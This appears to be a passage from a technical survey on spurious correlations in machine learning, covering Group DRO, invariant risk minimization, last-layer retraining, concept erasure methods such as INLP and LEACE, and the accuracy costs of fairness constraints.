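| Method | Environment labels? | Test accuracy where shape is invariant | Test accuracy where colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
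| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF ("learning from failures") and EIIL ("environment inference for invariant learning") are both designed to work without environment labels. LfF trains one model and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. EIIL uses a first model to guess the environments, assuming that this model relied on the spurious feature. That was a good assumption in the first world, where the spurious colour was the better predictor. In the second world, the better predictor was the feature the model should have used, so EIIL trained its model to avoid the right feature.

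The theorem applies well beyond coloured digits. For any pooled distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) of inputs and labels that comes from invariant and spurious features, there is another way to produce exactly the same distribution in which at least some of the spurious features are invariant. Telling the two kinds of feature apart therefore requires something besides the pooled data, such as a record of where the examples came from or an inductive bias (for example, a preference for features that are harder to learn). The theorem doesn't rule out that such a bias works well on most real datasets, and it may, but we can't confirm from the pooled data alone that it suits a particular one.

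Lin and colleagues propose ZIN, a method that uses side information, such as the time or place of each photograph, instead of a ready-made list of environments. ZIN looks for the division of the examples that makes the spurious features look as unstable as possible. Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN works if and only if two conditions hold. The side information must provide no further information about the label once the invariant features are known, and every spurious feature must look unstable under at least one division.

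One test of ZIN used the celebrity photographs in CelebA, sampled so that smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test condition. ZIN did no better than that when its side information was a single attribute other than gender (the candidates included glasses and a big nose), but it reached 63.5% with four such attributes and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

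### Three methods and the information they need

**Group DRO.** The name stands for group distributionally robust optimization. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who also created Waterbirds, sort the training examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four groups, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. An ordinary average hardly registers mistakes on 56 images. Group DRO replaces the average with the error of the worst group:

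$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta; (x, y))\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *g* is a group, and *P̂<sub>g</sub>* is the training examples in that group. The algorithm keeps a number for each group that sets how much the group counts. At every step it takes an example, computes the model's error on it, and raises the number for that example's group, raising it more for larger errors. It then rescales the numbers to add up to one and adjusts the model in proportion to the group's number. Groups with large errors therefore gain influence until their errors are no longer the largest.

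Group DRO fails if the network memorises its training data. A large network can fit every training image, including the rare ones, which leaves no training error to correct in any group. With standard settings on CelebA's hair-colour task, Group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent memorisation by either stopping training early or heavily penalising large weights. With the penalty, Group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

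A simpler method than Group DRO is to give rare groups a fixed extra weight in training. It did nearly as well as Group DRO on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are correlated with contradiction, it scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4% and well below Group DRO at 77.7%. The fixed weights apparently overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

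Group DRO requires someone to identify the spurious attribute in advance and record its value for every training example, although the model doesn't need those values once it is in use.

**Retraining the last layer.** Kirichenko and colleagues need far fewer labels. They train a network as usual on all the data, spurious correlations included. Then they replace its last layer with one trained on a small set in which all the groups are the same size. They build this set from held-out data, keeping every example from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the others. Reusing the training data for this step works noticeably worse.

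Retraining only the last layer on balanced data works because the network has usually learned the core features already. The ResNet-50 that scored 38.4% on Waterbirds was trained only on images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94% on the class it classified less accurately. It had learned the features needed to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

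This has limits. In another experiment, each picture had a simple digit in its top half and a harder image in its bottom half, and the digit matched the label in every training picture. The networks relied entirely on the digit and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new classifier could still recover the harder feature from the networks' representations when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did much less well when the bottom half showed a photograph of a car or truck.

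The table gives worst-group accuracies from Kirichenko and colleagues. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, and the task is to detect the toxic ones without relying on mentions of groups such as Muslims or women.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
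| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Labelling a small set gives most of the benefit of labelling everything, at least on these benchmarks. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on more realistic medical data. It could raise worst-group accuracy, but the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations. Similarly, in the ImageNet experiment with random characters, a model still relied partly on the carton watermark after its last layer was retrained.

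**Invariant risk minimization** needs training data from at least two environments and a record of which environment each example came from, but nobody has to name the spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). An older approach forced the representation to have the same distribution in every environment. They point out that this can remove information about the core feature, which may be more common in some environments than in others. If one hospital treats more pneumonia patients than another, its X-rays contain more signs of pneumonia, and a representation that had the same distribution for both hospitals would have to hide some of them.

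They ask instead for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment. In the notation of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), the problem is

$$\min_{\varphi,\, w} \sum_{e} L_e(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} L_e(\bar{w} \circ \varphi) \ \text{ for every environment } e$$

where φ turns an input into a representation, *w* is the classifier on top of it, and *L<sub>e</sub>* is the average error in environment *e*. In the world where the digits' colour is spurious, suppose that φ passes on only the colour. The best classifier should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single *w* is best in both and the constraint rules this φ out. If φ passes on only the shape, 75% confidence is right in both.

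The constraint is hard to enforce because checking each candidate φ means solving another minimization problem for every environment. Solving the problem exactly is generally infeasible, according to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), so researchers use approximations. The main guarantee that the result will carry over to new environments applies only to linear models trained in sufficiently diverse environments. Lin and colleagues mention reports that the method is less effective with large neural networks, largely because of overfitting, which is also a problem for Group DRO. A network that fits every training example perfectly has no error left in any training environment, so it satisfies the constraint whichever features it uses.

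The environments also have to differ in how strongly the unintended feature correlates with the label. If a watermark were equally common on cartons in both environments, invariant risk minimization would let the model rely on it.

Many other methods train without group labels, but Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all of them still use group-labelled data to choose their settings.

### Two shortcuts at once

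Real photographs contain many spurious correlations, but Waterbirds was built with one. Li and colleagues created UrbanCars to see what happens when there are two. Each picture shows a car in the middle, an object to its right and a scene behind it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country backgrounds include forest roads, and country objects include cows and horses.

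In the training pictures of each type of car, the background and the object each match the type 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the pictures (0.95 × 0.95), only the object in 4.75%, only the background in another 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%.

An ordinary ResNet-50 was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix of backgrounds and objects as the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual and by 11.2 points when only the object beside the vehicle was. When both were unusual, as with a truck in an alley next to a fire hydrant, accuracy fell by 69.2 points, to about 28%.

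Li and colleagues then tested four methods that use labels for the cues. Two were Group DRO and last-layer retraining. The third, subsampling, trains on a random subset with groups of equal size, and the fourth, domain-independent training, gives the network a separate output layer for each value of the cue. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in points, from the ordinary accuracy in the same row.

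| Method | Cues labelled | Ordinary accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0% | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
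| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7% | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2% | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
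| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

With labels for both cues, all four methods reduced both gaps, but they had drawbacks. Subsampling shrank every group to the size of the rarest, which left roughly 1% of the pictures to train on, and its ordinary accuracy fell to 71.1%. Given its results on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining did surprisingly badly when both cues were unusual.

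With labels for only one cue, every method reduced reliance on that cue and increased reliance on the other in all eight cases. The worst case was subsampling with object labels, which roughly quadrupled the gap for unusual backgrounds. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole game, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

This is probably because, once the groups are balanced for background, the background no longer helps the network guess the type of car, but the object still matches it 95% of the time, so the network relies on the object more. For linear models, there is a proof that dropping one spurious feature can increase reliance on another. But all eight models had a smaller gap than an ordinary network when both cues were unusual, and the developer of a real system would probably care about those pictures too.

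Methods that guess the cue labels had the same problem, and Li and colleagues found out why. EIIL and a similar method, JTT ("just train twice"), base their guesses on the mistakes of a briefly trained network. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The cue that the mistakes point to therefore depends on how long the network has trained. With a network trained for one pass, EIIL cut the background gap to 4.2 points and raised the object gap to 24.7. With a second pass, the object gap fell to 6.8 and the background gap rose to 21.5. JTT showed the same reversal.

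General-purpose training techniques gave mixed results. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, nearly tripled the background gap to 45.0 points. Mixup reduced both gaps slightly. Of these techniques, spectral decoupling, which discourages a network from producing extreme outputs, most reduced the gap when both cues were unusual, from 69.2 points to 36.1, but it barely changed the gap for backgrounds alone.

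Li and colleagues report the same effect on ImageNet, where the evidence is weaker. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures, or with altered backgrounds, increased the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons from 30 points to 36, a difference of three of the 50 carton photographs in the test set. EIIL had a larger effect, increasing the accuracy lost to watermarks across all classes from 25.4 points to 33.5.

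One remedy is the Last Layer Ensemble. For each shortcut, the developer alters the training images in a way that disrupts it, such as swapping the backgrounds of urban and country cars. A single network then gets several last layers, one trained on unaltered images and each of the others on images with one type of alteration. Another classifier estimates which type of alteration a new image most resembles and weights the last layers' answers accordingly. Keeping the layers separate matters because the alterations can interfere with one another. For instance, changing an image's texture can make a watermark stand out more.

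On UrbanCars, this method left gaps of 2.1 points for backgrounds, 2.7 for objects and 5.9 for both, with an ordinary accuracy of 96.7%. No other method in the comparison did as well on all of these together. On ImageNet, it reduced the carton boost from 30 points to 10, as well as reliance on texture and background. It needs no labels for individual images, but the developer must know how many shortcuts there are and what kind each one is, and have a way to disrupt them. Li and colleagues leave unknown shortcuts to future work.

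### Rare patterns and deleted data

Even a few examples that a filter misses can affect what a model learns. In one experiment from 2020, a face classifier whose training data included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background became more likely to identify any picture with a pink background as Tony Blair.

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) studied how many training examples a network needs to learn a spurious correlation in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They added a pattern, such as a small square or a layer of random noise, to a few training images from one class. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often it raised the network's estimated probability of that class by more than a tenth. They used three datasets of small images, each with at least 50,000 training examples. When the pattern was strong noise across the whole image,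 the networks learned it from one to three examples. Small patterns usually took more examples, and some networks hardly learned them at all.

Ordinary test scores did not reveal that a model had learned the pattern. On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% however many examples had the pattern. Results were similar with natural photographs, where the pattern was a setting, such as autumn or water, that appeared with only one class of object. Ten such photographs made a significant difference in five of nine trials. A few examples among 60,000 are already extremely diluted, so adding more clean data, which developers also try with language models, may not be enough to remove a pattern's effect.

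Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the pattern by deleting the examples that had caused it. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask to have their data removed, and retraining a model from scratch for every request takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed approximations that need less. One, incremental retraining, continues to train the existing network on the remaining data. The other, group influence, estimates how the network's weights would have differed without the deleted examples and adjusts the weights by that amount.

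Yang and colleagues gave both methods the exact list of examples with the pattern, between 3 and 100 of them, and continued the incremental retraining for as long as the original training. Even so, the networks responded to the pattern about as strongly as before on all three datasets. A likely reason incremental retraining failed is that the pattern doesn't occur in the remaining data, so relying on it never causes an error that training would correct.

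Both methods start from a network that has already learned the pattern. Training a new network without those examples should avoid it, if someone can find them all. Yang and colleagues also tried measures that require no knowledge of the pattern. Penalising large weights and adding noise to the training images both weakened the correlation without much loss of accuracy, but neither prevented it completely. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any few examples, provably prevents networks from learning such rare patterns, but the noise can reduce accuracy significantly.

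## Erasing a feature from a model's internal representation

Cleaning the training data can't fix a model that is already trained, but a developer can use concept erasure, which edits the model's representations so that a chosen attribute, such as gender or a watermark, can no longer be recovered from them. The best-known method has an exact mathematical guarantee, but only against simple linear predictors. Erasing an attribute so that no predictor can recover it also removes other information, including much of what the model needs for its task if the attribute is closely tied to the right answer.

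### Linear probes and repeated projection

The small classifier that researchers train to check whether a representation encodes a feature is usually a linear probe. If the representation of an input is a list of numbers *x*, the probe computes a score

$$w \cdot x + b = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$$

and predicts that the input has the feature if the score is above zero. Training adjusts only the probe's own weights *w* and *b*, so the model stays as it was. The weights *w* define a direction in the space of representations, and all the probe uses is how far each input lies along it.

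It is therefore easy to blind a particular probe by subtracting the part of every representation that lies along its direction:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Now *w* · *x*′ is zero for every input, but a new probe trained on *x*′ can often find the same feature along another direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats both steps on what remains until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common answer. For an attribute with two values, each round removes one dimension.

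"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) describes an attempt to erase gender from GloVe word embeddings, a type of embedding in which Caliskan and colleagues had found human-like associations. The experiment used the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words, judged by their position along the line from "she" to "he", and 7,500 neutral words. Before erasure, a linear classifier could tell the male-biased words from the female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of erasure, accuracy fell to 49.3%, no better than guessing.

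Removing ten directions found by INLP cut the accuracy of predicting gender to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", left it at 80.7%. Gender was evidently encoded in many ways that people would be unlikely to list.

After all 35 rounds of erasure, a neural network with a single hidden layer could still recover gender from the word embeddings with 85.0% accuracy. A different nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same embeddings, so one failed attempt to read a feature is weak evidence that the feature has gone. The words also kept many of their old neighbours. Ravfogel and colleagues compared each profession's original bias with the share of its 100 nearest neighbours that had originally been biased, and the correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. "Chemist", for example, may stay close to other scientific words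 that were originally associated with men.

INLP did make a classifier fairer in a more realistic test, which used 393,423 short biographies from the web. The classifier predicted each person's profession from 28 options, using representations from BERT, an early language model. After 300 rounds of projection, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

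So many rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the difference between the two groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less. INLP did better on Caliskan and colleagues' word-association test.

### LEACE and its guarantee

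Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated training with one formula. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure, and it transforms a representation *x* into

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (x - \mu)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- μ is the average representation.
- Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Σ<sup>1/2</sup> is its matrix square root.
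- Σ<sup>+1/2</sup> is the pseudoinverse of Σ<sup>1/2</sup>, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists.
- *P* is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of Σ<sup>+1/2</sup>Σ<sub>XZ</sub>, where Σ<sub>XZ</sub> is the covariance between the representation and the label *Z* of the concept to erase. With two groups, this space is a single direction at most.

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the average and rescales the space so that the representations vary equally in every direction. It then keeps only the part along the one direction in which the groups' averages differ, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result from *x*. Because of the rescaling, LEACE changes the representations less, in average squared distance, than any other affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that achieves the same erasure. Fitting the formula requires concept labels, but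 applying it to a new input does not.

After LEACE, both groups have the same average representation. This is equivalent to guaranteeing that, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. One such loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the right answer.

The proof that equal averages are enough takes only a few lines. Let η(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b* be any linear predictor and *m* the average that the groups share. For a convex loss ℓ, Jensen's inequality gives

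$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\eta(x), z) \mid Z = z\big] \;\geq\; \ell\big(\mathbb{E}[\eta(x) \mid Z = z],\, z\big) = \ell(\eta(m), z)$$

for each group *z*. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that ignores *x* and always outputs η(*m*). Since this constant does at least as well in every group, it does at least as well overall.

Even when this guarantee holds, a nonlinear function can sometimes recover the feature perfectly. Suppose each representation is one number, group A lies at +1 and −1, group B lies at +2 and −2, and all four values are equally common. Both groups average zero, so the guarantee already holds and LEACE would change nothing. But squaring the number gives 1 for everyone in group A and 4 for everyone in group B, which identifies the group perfectly. The later layers of a neural network can easily compute a similar function.

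Even a linear rule that assigns every number above 1.5 to group B gets three of the four cases right. That doesn't contradict the guarantee, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Under log loss, which is convex, the best linear predictor gives every case a probability of 50%.

Real representations behave much like the example. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four image models, testing 85 pairings of a task with an attribute to erase. They measured how well each attribute could still be recovered using AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 every time, as LEACE guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending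 on the image model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. A developer who checked only a linear probe on the original data would have wrongly concluded that the attributes were gone.

Some versions of erasure can give nonlinear predictors more information about the concept they are meant to remove. The research group EleutherAI warns that this can happen with a variant of LEACE that uses the true concept label of every input it transforms, because the transformation depends on the label. He et al. measured a similar effect with a method that other researchers had proposed for medical images, which also needs the attribute's value for each image.

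### Erasure that no predictor can undo

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much other information a representation can keep when no predictor of any kind can recover the concept. The answer uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy *H*(*X*) measures how uncertain the value of *X* is, and the mutual information *I*(*Z*; *X*) measures how much knowing *Z* reduces that uncertainty. The mutual information is zero exactly when *Z* and *X* are independent.

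Let *A* be the concept, *X* the original representation and *Z* the erased one, which the erasure computes from *X* alone. Perfect erasure means that *I*(*Z*; *A*) = 0. In that case,

$$I(Z; X) = I(Z; X \mid A) \leq H(X \mid A)$$

where *H*(*X* | *A*) is the uncertainty about the original representation that remains once the concept is known. The erased representation can keep at most the information that distinguishes inputs within a group.

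In the example with four numbers, *X* has an entropy of two bits, and one bit remains once the group is known. Perfect erasure can therefore keep at most one bit. Keeping only the sign reaches this limit. It turns +1 and +2 into "positive" and −1 and −2 into "negative", and it doesn't reveal the group because both groups are positive half of the time.

This works because the two groups have matching distributions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a construction that reaches the bound whenever the groups' distributions are permutations of one another, meaning the groups have the same number of possible values and the same set of probabilities. Each value in one group then has a partner of equal probability in the other, and the erasure maps both to the same output. The analysis assumes that representations take finitely many values, that there are more values than groups,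 and that no value occurs in two groups.

Now suppose group B is at +2 in 90% of cases and at −2 in only 10%. The sign then carries information about the group. Perfect erasure is still possible, but it has to label some of the +2 cases "negative" at random until the proportions match, and this randomness destroys information that the bound would allow it to keep.

The bound concerns only the amount of information, not its usefulness. Pairing +1 with −2 would keep the same amount of information as pairing +1 with +2, but any later calculation that depended on the sign would fail. With word embeddings, an erasure could in principle reach the bound by merging each male-leaning word with an unrelated female-leaning word that is equally common.

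In tests on artificial data, the new method erased the concept completely and reached the bound when the groups' distributions matched. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but left the concept detectable, while two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the concept but lost much of the other information. The new method also hid religion better than its competitors in an OpenAI embedding model's representations of online comments. Its guarantee didn't strictly apply in that test, because it had to estimate the groups' distributions from a finite sample of very long lists of numbers.

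### When the concept predicts the answer

Most developers care less about keeping information in general than about keeping what the task needs. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved a limit on that. If *Y* is the right answer, then every representation *Z* satisfies

$$I(Z; Y) \leq I(Z; A) + H(Y \mid A)$$

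The left-hand side is what the representation reveals about the answer. On the right are what it still reveals about the attribute and the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the attribute is known. One short derivation starts from the fact that *Z* can't reveal more about *Y* alone than about *Y* and *A* together:

$$I(Z; Y) \leq I(Z; Y, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; Y \mid A) \leq I(Z; A) + H(Y \mid A)$$

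In the extreme case, the attribute determines the answer, so *H*(*Y* | *A*) = 0. Removing all information about the attribute then removes all information about the answer too, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

Suppose every carton in ImageNet had the Chinese watermark and nothing else did. A representation that encoded only the shape of the box would still predict the watermark in that dataset, so an eraser that removed everything predictive of the watermark would have to remove the shape too. This limit depends on the dataset, and adding photographs of unmarked cartons would loosen it.

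Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues created this extreme case with CelebA photographs, training models to recognise blond hair while trying to remove information about sex. They deleted every blond man and every woman without blond hair from the training set, which left 89,754 photographs, and then tested six removal methods. The estimated information about sex in the representation was 0.57 with ordinary training and between 0.55 and 0.57 with the six methods (in units where a fair coin flip carries 0.69). On photographs of the deleted kinds, the model with ordinary training was 33.9% accurate, and no method did meaningfully better. When the task was to predict income from census data, accuracy on the deleted combinations was below 2% for every method.

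The methods worked when the link was weaker. As Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues strengthened it, each method reached a point where its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of ordinary training.

A strong but imperfect link is also a problem for LEACE. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A tube reveals a patient's treatment history, and classifiers are known to use it as a shortcut. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

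Suppose that a linear score for collapsed lungs is higher by *d*, on average, when the lung has collapsed. The difference in rates would make the average score about 0.77*d* higher for X-rays with a tube. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, so the score has to be 0.77*d* lower for an X-ray with a tube than for one with the same diagnosis and no tube. This makes treated cases harder to detect. It also means that anyone who knows the diagnosis can still learn something about the tube from the score. He and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable: when the attribute and the answer are associated, no representation can hide the attribute from linear predictors both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the task. (Groups with different base rates cause a related conflict for fair classifiers.)

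They therefore adapted LEACE to equalise the averages only among patients with the same diagnosis. The table gives AUROC scores for representations from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays.

| What a classifier tries to detect | Original | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
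| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score four times as much as the adapted version did, and hid the tube no better among patients with the same diagnosis. The classifier's score also fell for collapsed lungs without a tube, from 0.886 to 0.808. The diagnosis presumably matters most in these cases because nobody has acted on it yet. The small neural network's score fell little because the network could still recover the information that LEACE had hidden from linear predictors. On the celebrity photographs, where most of the links were weak, the adapted version had a much smaller advantage.

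### Why a probe can point at the wrong thing

INLP relies on its probes to find the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe is likely to pick up other features as well. Their proof assumes the conditions most favorable to the probe, where the concept and the task have separate features in the representation and the concept's own features are enough to predict the concept with 100% accuracy.

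The probe can still learn the wrong direction because training favours a wide margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If the task features match the concept in those examples, giving these features a little weight widens the margin, even when the probe is already perfectly accurate without them, so its direction tilts towards the task. Removing a tilted direction takes away some of the task information, leaves some of the concept behind and mixes the two. Further rounds of removal cannot undo this damage, and enough of them can erase the representation entirely.

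To test this without the proof's assumptions, Kumar and colleagues first trained "clean" classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. A good erasure method should leave such classifiers unchanged. The researchers then ran INLP with data in which the concept matched the task label at rates from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

| Dataset | Task | Concept to erase | Accuracy of the clean classifier after INLP |
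|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" | Chance |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60% |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Length of the sentence | 50% (chance) |

These results held in the first three datasets at every level of correlation above 50%. In the synthetic dataset, accuracy fell to chance at every level, and fell sooner when the correlation was stronger.

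Stopping INLP early, the natural remedy, can leave the classifier more reliant on the feature than it was at the start. In the synthetic data with an 80% match, the clean classifier ignored sentence length before INLP began. Its accuracy started to drop after a few rounds, and by then changing a sentence's length changed its predicted probability by about 25%.

Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier frozen in these tests, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues had retrained the last layer after erasure, which should recover some of the loss. Even with retraining, accuracy could still fall sharply when Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove race from a classifier of tweets' sentiment. When the positive tweets were evenly split between African American English and Standard American English, accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of them were in African American English, it fell from 84%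 to 67%, although the gap between the two groups also shrank, from 0.45 to 0.15.

Adversarial removal, an older approach, trains the model and a probe against each other, so that the model learns to do its task while making the probe fail. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, it reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI but left a substantial amount, and it made no significant difference on the two Twitter datasets. It also made a clean MultiNLI classifier start to use negation. The probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the concept has been removed. If the concept matches the task label 80% of the time, a probe can reach 80% from the task features alone, so that score could mean the concept was removed completely or hardly at all.

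These failures also undermine amnesic probing, a popular way of measuring a model's reliance on a concept. Researchers erase the concept with INLP and, if the model's performance drops, conclude that the model had been using it. By that test, they would have wrongly concluded that all of the clean classifiers used the concept.

LEACE trains no probe, but the direction it erases can have the same flaw. That direction depends on the difference between the groups' averages. He et al. show that this difference comes partly from the attribute itself and partly from the task. For example, X-rays with a chest tube differ on average from those without one partly because they are much more likely to show a collapsed lung.

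### Do concepts have neurons of their own?

Erasure would be easier if each concept had its own parts inside the network. For years, most researchers thought that individual neurons, the units that each produce one number in a layer, rarely represented a single concept. The AI company Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an image network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Switching it off to erase the concept of cats would also affect how the network processes cars.

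One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons. These directions can't all be perpendicular, so removing one would also remove a little of others. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a layer's numbers as a few active features from a much larger set.

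Recent work has partly restored the case for studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do. They then built a method for tracing those computations directly through the neurons.

If that holds widely, a developer might need to switch off only a few neurons to change a particular computation. But those neurons could still have other functions, like the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and a concept may be involved in many computations. Ravfogel and colleagues found gender spread over dozens to hundreds of directions in the word embeddings, and a developer who wanted to remove it by switching off neurons might need to switch off a similarly large number.

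Even if each neuron detected only one feature, any correlation between features in the data would remain. Suppose one neuron in a network detects only chest tubes and another detects only collapsed lungs. Switching off the first would stop the network from using tubes in its diagnoses. But a probe could still predict fairly well from the second neuron which patients had a tube, because most X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung. Switching off the tube neuron would therefore be enough for a hospital that only wanted the network to stop using tubes as a shortcut, but it would only partly protect treatment histories if the hospital wanted to keep them private.

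## What removal costs in accuracy

Removing an unintended pattern can lower a model's accuracy for two reasons. Sometimes the pattern reflects a real difference between groups, and a model that has to ignore it must make wrong predictions about some people. In other cases the pattern adds no information, but a model with too little training data was using it to fill gaps in what it had learned. Removal does not always lower accuracy, and sometimes raises accuracy a great deal for the people the model served worst.

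### Equal approval rates and unequal base rates

Suppose a bank's model predicts which applicants will repay a loan, and the bank wants it to approve the same share of applicants from two groups. Researchers call this requirement demographic parity. If *A* is the group and *Ŷ* is the prediction, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, it requires that

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1)$$

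If a developer erases group membership from a representation so thoroughly that no predictor can recover it, every classifier built on that representation will approve both groups at the same rate, which is demographic parity. Perfect erasure therefore reduces accuracy by at least as much as parity requires.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on that cost. It depends on the groups' base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the true answer is positive, which here means the share who would repay. If the base rates are *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub>, then under demographic parity the two groups' error rates satisfy

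$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \geq |p_0 - p_1|$$

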